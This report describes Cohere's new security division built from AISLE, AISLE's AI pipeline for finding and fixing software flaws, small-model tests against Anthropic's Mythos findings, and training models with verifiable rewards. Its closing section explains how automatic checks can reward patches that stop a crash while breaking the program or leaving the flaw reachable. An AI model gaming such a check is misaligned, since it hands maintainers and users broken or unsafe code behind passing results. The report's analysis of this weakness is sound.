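# Cohere Cyber: the security division Cohere built from AISLE under Ondřej Vlček

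## How Cohere Cyber was formed

Cohere Cyber is the cybersecurity division of Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models. Cohere set it up in November 2026 around AISLE, a newly acquired start-up whose AI system searches software for security flaws and prepares fixes. AISLE's chief executive, Ondřej Vlček, heads the division. The division aims to combine the development of advanced AI models with security technology, Brejlová reported in *Kanadský globální hráč dokončil akvizici českého startupu Aisle* for the Czech technology site Lupa.cz. Because the division is only weeks old, most public information about it comes from Cohere and AISLE's founders and describes plans.

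### The two companies

Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere in 2019. The company is based in Toronto, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm that advised it on an earlier purchase. Cohere makes language models called Command, along with models for search, translation and reading documents. It also sells North, a platform on which an organisation's staff can use AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Its customers are companies and governments. In its funding announcement of 29 October, Cohere (2026) described itself as a provider of "sovereign AI" for regulated industries and the public sector. Sovereign AI is AI that a country or organisation can run while keeping control of its data, infrastructure and operation. In the strictest case, the system is air-gapped, or physically cut off from the internet and other outside networks.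 Cohere employs more than 800 people. The October announcement marked the first close of a funding round in which Cohere aims to raise C$7 billion.

AISLE is much smaller. It had about 40 staff in autumn 2025, according to CzechTrade's *Czech Millionaire Ondřej Vlček Launches New Global Cybersecurity Venture Aisle* (2025), and about 50 when Cohere bought it. Vlček, who had run the Czech antivirus company Avast, founded AISLE with Jaya Baloo, a security executive, and Stanislav Fort, an AI researcher who had worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Cohere gives the founding year as 2024, while several news reports give 2025, probably because the founders worked in secret for about a year before presenting the company in October 2025. At launch, AISLE (2025) offered a system that finds flaws, ranks them and writes patches for a person to review. The company's private investors included Jeff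 Dean, the chief scientist at Google, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Press reports differ on whether AISLE is American or Czech. The Czech news agency ČTK, in Hospodářské noviny's *Nové angažmá Ondřeje Vlčka* (2026), called it an American start-up with a development centre in Prague, although a photo caption beside the same article calls it Czech. The Canadian technology news site BetaKit, in *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle* (2026), put its headquarters in Prague. The Canadian Press, in BNN Bloomberg's *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle* (2026), described the company as split between San Francisco and Prague. This best fits AISLE's launch announcement, which the company issued from both cities. ČTK did not explain the American label, which may reflect where the company is legally registered. The evidence establishes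 only that some of AISLE's three founders are Czech and that it has offices in both the United States and the Czech Republic.

### Vulnerabilities and how they are repaired

AISLE's work depends on a handful of security terms, and one invented example is enough to explain them.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to do harm. For example, a free program that opens image files might set aside memory for a title of 100 characters but never check the title's actual length. An attacker can then make an image with a far longer title, so that the surplus is written into neighbouring memory and causes the computer to run the attacker's instructions.

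A flaw is a zero-day if the program's maintainers, the people who look after it, do not know about the flaw when somebody finds it. The name means that they have had no days to repair it. (Some people use the word only for flaws that attackers already know and use. AISLE's launch announcement contains both senses, but here the word has the wider one.) The finder reports the flaw privately, and the maintainers decide whether it is real. A confirmed vulnerability normally gets a CVE number, a standard public identifier that lets the program's users check whether their copy has the flaw. Only authorised organisations may assign these numbers. AISLE became one of them not long before the sale, as Sedlák reported in *Vlčkův AI startup Aisle má další zářez*.

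Remediation means repairing the flaw, which in the example takes a line or two of code that checks the length of the title before the program stores it. Somebody writes that change as a patch, and the maintainers accept it and release a new version. Users remain exposed until they install it, so finding flaws doesn't protect anyone by itself. AISLE has offered repair as well as discovery from the start. Cohere credits AISLE with more than 500 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers in its first year in public.

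### From a customer project to a completed purchase

Vlček wrote on LinkedIn that he first dealt with Cohere during a project with a customer, and that the two teams gradually found that their technologies complemented each other. Brejlová, who reported this in *Ondřej Vlček znovu oficiálně ve světové kybernetické lize*, did not name the customer or give the date.

On 15 October 2026 the companies announced that they had signed a letter of intent. Such a letter states that two parties intend to make a deal and usually leaves the binding terms to a later contract, so Cohere called the deal a "proposed agreement". Cohere gave no expected closing date, but it had already chosen the name Cohere Cyber, planned a post for each of the three founders, and promised to expand in Prague.

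The deal closed about four weeks later. Vlček announced the closing on LinkedIn around 10 November. Cohere introduced Baloo as its first chief information security officer on 12 November, and on 13 November it announced that it had completed the purchase.

In the same post, Cohere welcomed the team behind cubic, a London start-up whose AI checks programmers' code changes for mistakes before they become part of a product. This was apparently the first public sign of the deal. Cubic's team is to set up what Cohere calls a "secure coding vertical", a group devoted to writing safe software, according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026). Its tools are also meant to help Cohere's own engineers find vulnerabilities, improve their code and work faster. BetaKit described the new group as part of Cohere but did not say whether it would belong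 to Cohere Cyber, so it is unclear whether Vlček will run it.

### Cohere's other deals in 2026

Cohere says it has made four acquisitions or mergers this year, including AISLE and cubic. In May it bought Reliant AI, a company founded in 2023 with offices in Montreal and Berlin, which makes software that analyses data for drug companies and healthcare. According to Baker McKenzie, Reliant founder Karl Moritz Hermann became Cohere's vice president of AI verticalizations, the adaptation of AI to particular industries, and his co-founder Marc Bellemare became vice president of modelling. Cohere later did much the same with AISLE's founders, bringing them into its management and putting at least one of them to work on its models.

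The largest of the four deals is the merger with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, dated the agreement to 16 September, while ČTK put it in April. The two dates probably refer to different stages of the same negotiation. Cohere has said the combined business will have headquarters in Berlin and Toronto.

It is unclear whether that merger had closed by 13 November. On that day, Cohere wrote that it had completed four transactions in 2026, including Aleph Alpha, while BetaKit described the merger as in its final stages. Cohere's announcement of 15 October refers to its "acquisitions of Reliant AI and Aleph Alpha" in the copy distributed through a press-release service, but to a "partnership with Aleph Alpha" in the copy on its website. BetaKit reported in mid-October that the merger still needed regulators'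 approval, so "acquisitions" was premature, and Cohere's November count may have been too. BetaKit's November description may have been out of date, because the article it linked to as support was published before mid-October and the approvals could have arrived in between. The safest description is that the companies had agreed to merge and that Cohere regarded the deal as done.

If Aleph Alpha is already part of the group, Cohere Cyber starts with a large sister company in Germany and that company's customers. If not, the division's European base is mainly AISLE's office and the small Reliant team in Berlin.

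### Who runs what

All three founders have taken senior posts at Cohere, but only one of those posts is to run the new business.

- Vlček is senior vice president of Cohere Cyber and leads the division.
- Baloo is chief information security officer of the whole company. Her task is to protect Cohere itself: its models, its systems and the data that customers entrust to it. She held the same kind of post at three earlier employers, among them Avast and the Dutch telecoms company KPN.
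- Fort is vice president for AI security. He joins the teams that research and train Cohere's core models, and he leads its research on AI security.

Fort was AISLE's chief scientist and led the research behind its product. According to an AISLE statement cited by Brejlová, at Cohere he is to work with Ivan Zhang, the co-founder and chief technology officer, on connecting security research with the training of foundation models, the large general models on which many applications are built. This makes his post unusual, because the person who knows most about how AISLE's system was designed will spend at least part of his time outside the division that sells it. The arrangement could bring AISLE's methods into Cohere's models, as both companies hope, but it could also leave Cohere Cyber short of its leading researcher. The outcome will depend on how he divides his time, which Cohere's October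 announcement does not cover.

In the text of that announcement, Cohere gives Baloo responsibility for security "across the company" and Fort a place in core model research, and it repeated both descriptions in November. A heading above that text instead places the leadership roles of all three founders "within newly-formed Cohere Cyber", but the specific job descriptions are better evidence. Brejlová also lists Baloo as chief information officer, the executive in charge of a company's internal technology, though Cohere uses only the security title in its own posts.

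A spokesperson for AISLE told BetaKit that all of its roughly 50 full-time employees would move to Cohere, and ČTK, citing Reuters, reported the same figure from Cohere. Brejlová wrote in October that most of the team would go. The higher figure is probably right, since it comes from both companies. The October announcement does not give the number who would join Vlček's business, Baloo's security office or Fort's research. If ten of them followed Fort into model research, Cohere Cyber would begin with a fifth fewer people than AISLE had.

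### What Cohere has not disclosed

Cohere published no financial terms with the letter of intent or at the closing. The one public hint about the price is in a 19 November interview with Vlček, *Nechtěli jsme to hned prodat, ale tahle šance se neopakuje* (Mareš, 2026). Its introduction refers to a "billion" transaction ("miliardová" in Czech) without giving a currency or a source.

If the sum is in Czech crowns, a billion is roughly 46 million dollars at the exchange rate ČTK used in October, about 21.7 crowns to the dollar. A Czech newspaper writing for Czech readers could easily mean crowns, and the adjective can also cover any sum in the billions. Mareš recalled that Vlček had once been sure AISLE would become a "unicorn", a start-up worth at least a billion dollars, and added that things had turned out differently. This slightly favours the smaller sum, but he may only have meant that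 the founders sold the company early instead of building it up alone. The price is unknown, so "a billion-dollar deal" would be a guess. According to a photo caption with the interview, AISLE's employees will also gain from the sale, by an unstated amount.

Other basic facts about the division are missing as well:

- Budget. Cohere has promised "a substantial long-term investment in Prague", with no sum and no period attached. The new funding round could pay for a great deal, and BetaKit reported in November that Cohere had secured most of the 7 billion Canadian dollars, but Cohere has not announced what share will go to security.
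- Headcount. Vlček stressed the supply of technical talent in Prague when he announced the closing, but he gave no number of people the division is to employ, as Brejlová noted.
- Products. In October Cohere listed things it expects to do better with AISLE's technology, among them detecting threats, monitoring AI agents and protecting sensitive data. These are aims. The list contains no product name, price or release date.

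As of early December 2026, Cohere does not appear to have launched anything under the Cohere Cyber name. The most recent substantive public statement is Vlček's interview of 19 November, in which he said he did not quite see the sale as an exit, because he was staying and could now work on a larger scale.

Cohere already sold some security functions before the purchase. On 5 October, ten days before the letter of intent became public, it released North 2, a new version of its platform with added cybersecurity features, according to MobileSyrup's *Cohere rolls out Enterprise AI platform North 2* (2026). Cohere Cyber did not build those features. The first real evidence of what the division can do will be a product or a repaired vulnerability that Cohere attributes to it after the closing.

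## AISLE's system and the case for security tools that work with any model

AISLE sells a security system that chooses code for an AI model to examine, checks the model's findings and prepares fixes. The company calls the system model-agnostic, meaning it can run on models from different developers. AISLE has described this commercial product only in outline, but in April 2026 it published the code for a much simpler tool, nano-analyzer.

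### From source code to an accepted patch

Finding and fixing a flaw involves several separate tasks, which Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, set out in April 2026. Together with AISLE's other posts, his account gives this sequence:

1. Selecting code. A large project can contain hundreds of thousands of files. The system narrows them down to the functions (short blocks of a program that each do one job) that are worth examining. Code that reads data from outside is an obvious candidate, because an attacker can choose that data.
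2. Proposing flaws. A model reads the selected code and describes what might be wrong with it. For the image program in the earlier example, it would point out that nothing checks the length of the title.
3. Discarding false alarms. The system examines each proposal again and looks for reasons to reject it. A warning about a missing length check is wrong if the program already checks the length somewhere else.
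4. Confirming the rest. The system assesses whether an attacker could really use the flaw and how much harm would follow. AISLE's October 2026 release added "proof of exploitability" and "memory-safety proofs", according to a notice published alongside Vlček (2026), in *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI*. The notice does not explain how either works.
5. Drafting a patch. AISLE (2026) reported that three of the flaws it found in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were repaired with fixes that its platform had generated.
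6. Handing over. AISLE reports its findings to the maintainers, who decide what to accept.

People take part mainly at the start and end of the process. In the version sold to software teams, described in AISLE's *SHIP WITH CONFIDENCE*, a developer starts a review by tagging the tool in a pull request, a proposed change to a program's code. The tool posts its findings and suggested fixes as comments, and the team can keep them private. When AISLE examines open-source software on its own initiative, the project's maintainers judge the findings. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, stressed that curl's maintainers decided whether each finding was real and whether it deserved a CVE number.

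AISLE does not appear to have said how much its staff check reports before sending them out. The system, which AISLE and Cohere both call "autonomous", could therefore involve a fair amount of human work.

Other developers have arrived at a similar design. *OpenAnt* (2026) presents an open-source system that combines conventional program analysis with a language model's reasoning. Like AISLE's system, it breaks the code into parts, challenges each suspected flaw and then tests it by running the software. Because this sequence is public, any advantage AISLE has must lie in how well it carries out each step, which outsiders cannot inspect.

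### Nano-analyzer, a simplified instance

Nano-analyzer is a single file of about 1,700 lines. It skips the first step in the sequence above, because it reads every file instead of choosing among them. It then works in three stages, as Fort, in *System Over Model*, explained:

- A model writes a short briefing on the file, covering what the code does, where outside data enters and how much memory the program sets aside for it.
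- The model reads the file again together with the briefing and lists possible flaws.
- A sceptical reviewer, which is another call to a model, tries to refute each serious finding. It can search the rest of the project for a safeguard that would make the finding wrong. This happens five times by default, and each new reviewer sees the earlier arguments. A last call, the "arbiter", reads all the rounds and gives the verdict.

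Each finding also gets a confidence score, the share of rounds in which the reviewer judged it valid. Four rounds out of five gives 80%.

Nano-analyzer does not run the code it examines or write patches. In the tool's documentation, *Nano-analyzer*, AISLE calls it a research prototype and tells users to verify every finding by hand. It is tuned only for memory-handling errors in C and C++ programs. Because it analyses each file separately, it will probably miss flaws that arise from how several files interact.

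The default model was GPT-5.4-nano, then the smallest and cheapest that OpenAI offered. Fort wrote that it could find a flaw more than 20 years old but could not reliably put its answers into a standard data format, so a good part of the tool's code exists only to interpret the model's output.

### Why filtering matters

A hypothetical example shows why so much of the system deals with false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 are flawed, and a detector catches 80% of the flawed functions but wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. It finds 8 real flaws and raises about 200 false alarms. A maintainer who works through the list will meet about 25 false alarms for every real flaw and may well stop reading.

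If a second check rejects 190 of the 200 false alarms and, by mistake, one of the 8 real flaws, 17 alarms remain, of which 7 (about 41%) are real. The system then misses one more real flaw, but the list is short enough for a person to read.

Improving the detector's ability to catch flaws would do far less. A detector that caught all 10 flaws but still wrongly flagged 2% of the sound code would raise 210 alarms, about 5% of them real. Cutting the wrong flags from 2% to 0.1% would leave 8 real flaws among 18 alarms, even without a second check. Accuracy on sound code therefore matters more here, but it could come from a filter in the system or from a better model, so this calculation doesn't settle which of the two a security company should invest in.

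A summary of a conference talk by Krivka and Vlček (2026), in *AI Found 12 Zero-Days In OpenSSL*, gives AISLE's system a false positive rate below 5%. Strictly, a false positive rate is the share of sound code that gets flagged, and 5% would mean about 500 false alarms in the invented program above. AISLE almost certainly means the share of its finished findings that turn out to be wrong, and a rate below 5% by that measure would be very good.

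Poorly filtered reports have already burdened maintainers. According to AISLE's post *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, curl cancelled its bug bounty, which paid outsiders to report flaws, because of a flood of worthless AI-generated reports. Vlček, in *How AISLE is helping secure critical open source projects*, called expert human attention the scarcest resource in the field. Baloo told Bressers (2026), in *Finding difficult vulnerabilities with Jaya Baloo from AISLE*, that she at first urged Fort not to build another scanner because security chiefs already had more reported flaws than they could fix. She changed her mind when his version raised fewer false alarms and found flaws that other tools had missed.

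### The argument AISLE made before the sale

AISLE argues that a model supplies only part of the result. Security specialists decide what code the model reads, what questions it gets and what evidence a finding needs, and a company earns maintainers' trust by sending them accurate reports. In Fort's words, "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", where a moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy.

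He found support in the methods of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In April 2026 Anthropic had presented Mythos, a model it offered only to selected organisations, and publicised serious flaws that Mythos had found. Anthropic's engineers first had a model rank each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, and began with the highest, rather than simply giving Mythos a whole operating system. AISLE had used Anthropic's models among others, and Fort reported that the best performer varied widely from task to task. A company that commits to one model therefore gives up the best result on some tasks.

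Developers charge for models by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, so a defender with a fixed budget can pay an expensive model to read selected code or a cheap one to read everything. Flaws often survive for decades in places where nobody thought to look, so wide coverage can make up for weaker reasoning. Vlček wrote in *Your Security Shouldn't Depend on Someone Else's API* that when tokens are expensive, organisations ration them and drop the least promising leads first, which is where he thinks serious flaws lie.

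Vlček also argued that security work suits small specialist models because the tasks are well defined and the answers can be checked. He cited IBM's CyberPal 2.0, a family of small security models with 4 to 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which matched or beat much larger models on security benchmarks. He said compact models also matched the best ones in AISLE's internal tests, at about ten times the speed, but he gave no data to support this.

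Cisco, the network equipment company, has since taken a similar approach. In July 2026 it released two small open-weight models called Antares, which anyone can download and run. Cisco said they performed about as well as much larger models, according to Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026). However, Cisco designed them to locate known vulnerabilities in a company's code, which is easier than discovering new ones.

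The last part of the argument concerns access to models. On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every customer, only 72 hours after releasing them. The US Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not easily identify them in real time. Two days later, Vlček argued that a security team that relies on a single outside model can lose part of its defences overnight, through no fault of its own. The reasons for the order were still in dispute when Security Boulevard's *When the Frontier Blinks* (2026) appeared, but the argument does not depend on them. Vlček pointed out that suppliers also retire models, raise prices and tighten their terms of use without notice.

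Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, reached much the same conclusion. Its engineers treat models as interchangeable, partly because a model can become unavailable and partly because a single model tends to examine code the same way each time, so using several finds more flaws.

In the same essay, though, Vlček called the model the "reasoning layer" of a security system and acknowledged that changing it can change the system's behaviour at the deepest level. A model-agnostic system will keep running after a swap, but it may not find the same flaws, so a careful customer would have to test it again.

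### Small models and the flaws publicised for Mythos

To support the claim that cheaper models can do much of the work, Fort showed small models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had publicised for Mythos. Each model got one request and had no tools or way to run code.

The first was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. It resembles the image example because the program copies data from the network into a fixed-size space without checking that it fits. Fort gave eight models the single function that contained the flaw and told them that the function handles login data arriving over the network and that the sender supplies the length value. The models were GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, Codestral 2508 from Mistral, Kimi K2, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek R1, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemma 4 31B. All eight found the flaw and judged it serious. The smallest,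 GPT-OSS-20B, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

The second flaw, in a related system called OpenBSD, was 27 years old and much subtler. Finding it requires working out how a comparison between two numbers goes wrong when they are very far apart. Fort's grades for the same eight models ranged from A+ to F on this flaw. GPT-OSS-120B recovered the whole chain of reasoning and proposed essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's own. Kimi K2 recovered part of the chain. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, classified the code as secure.

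A third test used a short piece of Java code that looks dangerous but is harmless because the program discards the user's input before using it. Fort gave it to more than 25 models. GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek R1 correctly identified the code as harmless, while many larger models raised a false alarm. Fort described this as close to inverse scaling, a pattern in which smaller models do better. His full results look more mixed. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both leading models when he first ran the test in May 2025, answered correctly every time, and several small models failed. These results better fit his broader claim that ability in security work is "jagged" and doesn't rise smoothly with size or price.

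Mythos had also turned the FreeBSD flaw into a working attack, using a method that none of the small models produced, and Fort did not claim that they equal Mythos. He argued that defenders need to build working attacks less often than they need to find, sort and repair flaws.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Fort's tests gave the models the right function, and sometimes hints about what to consider, whereas Mythos had started from a whole codebase. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* makes this objection at length, and notes that well-known sceptics had widely cited Fort's results as evidence against Anthropic. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Mythos's task to finding a needle in a haystack, and the small models' task to telling a needle from a single straw.

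Within days, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20B the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort called this a fair test and repeated it with more models, three times each. The six models with complete results found the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but they also reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. GPT-OSS-20B, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw every time on both versions. Their perfect detection scores are therefore weaker evidence than they first seemed, although the models did describe the actual flaw rather than just calling the code unsafe.

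Fort had conceded in the original post that his results were an upper limit on what the models would do in a fully independent search. His first answer was that a good security system narrows the view in this way anyway, in its selection stage. His second answer was nano-analyzer, which he built to test whether small models could manage without being told where to look.

He began with the same FreeBSD flaw, but this time he gave the models the complete 1,653-line file, with no hint about where the problem lay. Three of the models had also taken the earlier test, so their results can be compared. The figures give the number of correct answers in three runs, as Fort and Fort reported in the two posts.

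| Model | Function alone: found the flaw | Function alone: cleared the repaired code | Nano-analyzer: found the flaw | Nano-analyzer: cleared the repaired code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first row is the best evidence in these tests for AISLE's view. The same small model went from always flagging the repaired code as vulnerable to always clearing it, though it missed the real flaw once. The amount of code and the instructions changed along with the filter, so the filter may not explain all of the improvement. The other two rows show that the model still matters, because one model found the flaw every time and the other found it only once in the same system. The gap was similar for a harder flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, which GPT-5.4 found in all three runs and the much cheaper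 GPT-5.4-nano found in one. Three runs per model are too few to give exact rates.

Fort then ran nano-analyzer with GPT-5.4-nano over the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. The scan took ten hours, and all the experiments together cost less than 100 dollars in model fees. Hundreds of findings passed the tool's own review. AISLE's researchers used AI coding assistants to help examine the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. Some were real and previously unreported, among them a memory error about 26 years old. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* later reported that maintainers had confirmed and patched new bugs from the scan, including that one.

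This answers a good part of the objection, because nobody pointed the small model at those flaws. But people and other AI tools did the final sorting, and Fort did not report which models those tools used. He reasoned that a flaw the tool finds in one file will also turn up in a scan of the whole system, since the tool treats each file separately. That is true of the first alarm, but it doesn't establish whether the Mythos flaw would have ranked among the 30 to 40 findings that somebody read.

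AISLE's later claim that nano-analyzer reproduced the Mythos finding at up to 600 times lower cost needs the same care. The figure compares prices per token, and Fort called the price he used for Mythos speculative. It leaves out the researchers' time and doesn't measure the cost of each confirmed flaw.

At least one outsider, clearbluejar, has tried to repeat the work. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran nano-analyzer on about 50 FreeBSD files with GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 4 31B. Both models at first appeared to miss the Mythos flaw, but clearbluejar qualified that result after a second run. This fits Fort's own figures, in which small models found the flaw on only some runs.

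In the discussion under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort also told the essay's author not to confuse "toy experiments with tiny models" with the performance of AISLE's real system on heavily checked software such as curl and OpenSSL. His distinction was fair, as nano-analyzer is deliberately crude and he expected it to miss most of the OpenSSL flaws that the real system had found. However, AISLE has not published which models its commercial system used for those discoveries. Its successes can therefore show that a well-built system matters a great deal, but not that small, cheap models were enough.

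### Which models the merged system will use

Neither AISLE nor Cohere appears to have said which models the system will run on now that the purchase is complete. Cohere wrote in its October announcement that a foundation model and the specialised system around it can reinforce each other, but it named no model for the combined system. Vlček didn't name one either in the remarks Brejlová reported from his announcement of the closing.

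AISLE was not much more specific before the sale. In June it described its system as using "widely available models". Customers of its one-time code audit can choose between AISLE's own optimised models and models they bring themselves, according to its product page, *AI That Secures the World's Critical Software*.

If Cohere keeps that choice and extends it to the whole product, customers could continue to use another developer's model. If Cohere's Command models become the only option, customers would again depend on one supplier's models, which Vlček warned them about in June. Customers who run the models on their own machines would face less risk of an overnight shutdown, but they could no longer switch to whichever model does best on a given task.

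## The case for building models and security tools in one company

Cohere bought AISLE on the theory that a foundation model and the security system around it improve each other, so a company gains by developing both. Before the sale, AISLE argued that most of the value lies in the system and treated models as replaceable parts. Cohere gives the model a larger role and wants AISLE's research done closer to the training of Cohere's own models.

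The theory is that better models produce a better security system, and that hard security problems help a developer evaluate and train its models if a computer can check the answers. In its October announcement, Cohere saw "an opportunity to build more capable cybersecurity systems", but it said only that it was "exploring" how such problems could help with training. It does not appear to have announced any model trained on AISLE's work.

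### What a better model adds

The choice of model matters a great deal even when the surrounding system stays the same. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Cisco's small security models, compared more than 20 models on the same task. Each model received a general description of a type of flaw and had 15 commands to search a software project and name the vulnerable files. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model names wrong files or misses vulnerable ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.012, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.229 on its highest reasoning setting.

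Longer searches did not make up for poor judgement. GPT-5.5 did slightly better with 30 commands than with 15, but much worse with 100, because it collected more suspicious files than it could sort out.

These results support the first claim, but they don't explain why AISLE needed to join a model developer. It could already use better models from several suppliers. It could also have trained its own model, as Cisco did with Antares. Cisco started from models IBM had released and trained on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

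A merger gives a security company access to a large general model while its developer is still training it. At Cohere, Fort may be able to put his team's own security problems into the training of the Command models, which no outside security company can do with Claude or GPT.

### How a model learns from a known flaw

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task several times, a program checks whether each attempt works, and training updates the model based on the results. The reward is called "verifiable" because it comes from this automatic check rather than a person's judgment.

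Cohere has not published a training recipe for security tasks, so the example here shows the general method. It uses the image program from earlier, which never checks the length of a title.

1. The model receives the flawed program and a report of the crash. The checking program holds an image whose overlong title causes that crash.
2. The model writes eight patches, each in a separate attempt.
3. The checking program applies each patch, opens the harmful image and runs the program's ordinary tests. A patch passes if the crash has gone and normal images still open.
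4. A passing patch earns a reward of 1 and a failing patch earns 0.
5. The training software compares the eight rewards and adjusts the model's parameters, so that it becomes more likely to write patches like those that passed.

Suppose two of the eight patches pass. The average reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around the average, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. A common way to score each attempt is to subtract the average from its reward and divide by the standard deviation:

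- Each passing patch scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73.
- Each failing patch scores (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

Training makes the model more likely to write patches like the two that passed and less likely to write patches like the six that failed. Researchers call this technique group relative policy optimisation because it scores each attempt against the others in its group.

The same arithmetic limits how difficult the problems can be. If only one patch in eight passes, it scores about +2.65, so the model learns a lot from a rare success. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time, compared with 10% for a model with a 25% chance. Some of the flaws AISLE is known for finding went undetected for decades, and they may be too hard to be useful in early training.

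Researchers deal with this by starting with easier tasks or giving credit for partial answers. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) describes a model trained first on repairs in one or two places in the code and finally on repairs in more than five. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) describes a model trained to detect flaws, which gets part of the reward for naming a closely related type of weakness.

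### What Cisco and Xiaomi achieved

Cisco first trained the three Antares models to imitate worked examples of security reasoning and code searches, then used reinforcement learning on real projects with known flaws. The reward depended mainly on whether the model named the right files, and to a lesser extent on whether it used its tools properly and gathered evidence before answering. Vijay and colleagues tested the models on 500 tasks from 290 projects, none of which had appeared in the reinforcement learning.

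| Model size (parameters) | F1 after imitation | F1 after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.108 | 0.135 |
| 1 billion | 0.188 | 0.209 |
| 3 billion | 0.198 | 0.223 |

The largest Antares model nearly matched GPT-5.5 and beat GLM-5.2, an open-weight model about 250 times its size. However, IBM's original models scored close to zero, so imitation accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the largest Antares model's final score. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards added the rest and made the results more consistent from run to run.

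The smallest model improved partly by naming more files, 4.2 per task instead of 1.3. It found more of the vulnerable files, but a slightly larger share of its answers were wrong. This is a poor tradeoff for a company like AISLE, which depends on sending maintainers few false alarms, so a reward suited to AISLE would have to penalise wrong answers more heavily.

The test also did not measure false alarms on sound code, because every project contained a flaw of the type described. The benchmark has a second part with repaired code, where the correct answer is that nothing is wrong, but Vijay and colleagues did not run it. GPT-5.5 overtook Antares on projects larger than 10 megabytes, which made up 223 of the 500 tasks. Many of the programs that matter most to AISLE, such as operating systems, are that large.

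Cohere hopes that security problems will help it improve its general models, not just build a specialist one. Antares offers modest support for this. It competed with larger models trained to find the code behind ordinary bug reports, although its own imitation stage had included general code searches. Its overall skill at using software tools stayed about the same as the IBM models'.

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, has come closer to what Cohere describes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports on two large general models that Xiaomi trained with reinforcement learning on coding, office work, visual design and cybersecurity together. The larger model has about a trillion parameters, and its reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million. Its score on a software engineering test rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and it also improved on Xiaomi's own security benchmark.

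Xiaomi has therefore shown that a developer can improve a large model's security skills by including security problems in its training. The model learned from all four kinds of task at once, so it is unclear how much those problems helped with anything else. To measure such an effect, Cohere would have to compare versions of the same model trained with and without AISLE's problems.

### Turning AISLE's discoveries into training problems

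Brejlová reported that Fort is meant to connect the two sides by working with co-founder Ivan Zhang. According to a biography from the CDA Institute (2026), a Canadian defence research organisation, Zhang oversees important parts of product development and works closely with government customers. He also founded the group that became Cohere's research lab. He is well placed to get security work into both the models and the products that governments buy.

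To turn a confirmed vulnerability into a training problem, somebody has to preserve the flawed version of the program, find an input that triggers the flaw, write a reliable check and keep the published repair out of the model's reach. AISLE's engineers probably have much of this material already, because they need it to convince maintainers that a flaw is real.

The supply is small, though. Xiaomi's training used 1,568 problems per step, so the 500 or so vulnerabilities from AISLE's first year would fill about a third of a step. A model can train on the same problem more than once, but it will eventually memorise the answers. AISLE's discoveries are therefore likely to be more useful as a demanding test of finished models than as the main training material. Its methods of checking findings may be more useful for training, since Cohere could apply them to the much larger public collections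 of known flaws.

Cohere's customers will not necessarily add to the supply of training data. Cohere (2025) explained in its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* that it has no access to a customer's data when the customer runs the software on its own machines. Flaws that AISLE's system finds on those machines will help train Command only if the customer shares them.

### Checks that accept bad repairs

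A maintainer's decision to accept a patch is the best evidence that it works, but maintainers can't review every attempt a model makes during training. Each step of Xiaomi's training involved about 25,000 attempts. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review of patches as usually reliable but too laborious for the number of flaws awaiting repair. Training therefore has to rely on an automatic check, which can be wrong.

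In the image example, a patch could ignore all titles. The harmful image would no longer cause a crash, and the patch would pass unless one of the ordinary tests checked for a title. Another patch could check the title's length in one part of the program while a second part still copied titles unchecked. It would pass if the harmful image never reached that second part. Both patches would earn the full reward, and the model would learn to write more like them.

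Such errors are common. *CodeMechanic* (2026) reports a manual review of 51 AI-written patches that all stopped the original crash. Seventeen of them broke something the program was supposed to do. The other 34 protected acceptably against the reported flaw, but only half of those behaved the same as the developers' own repair. A training run that checked only whether the crash stopped would have rewarded a harmful patch one time in three.

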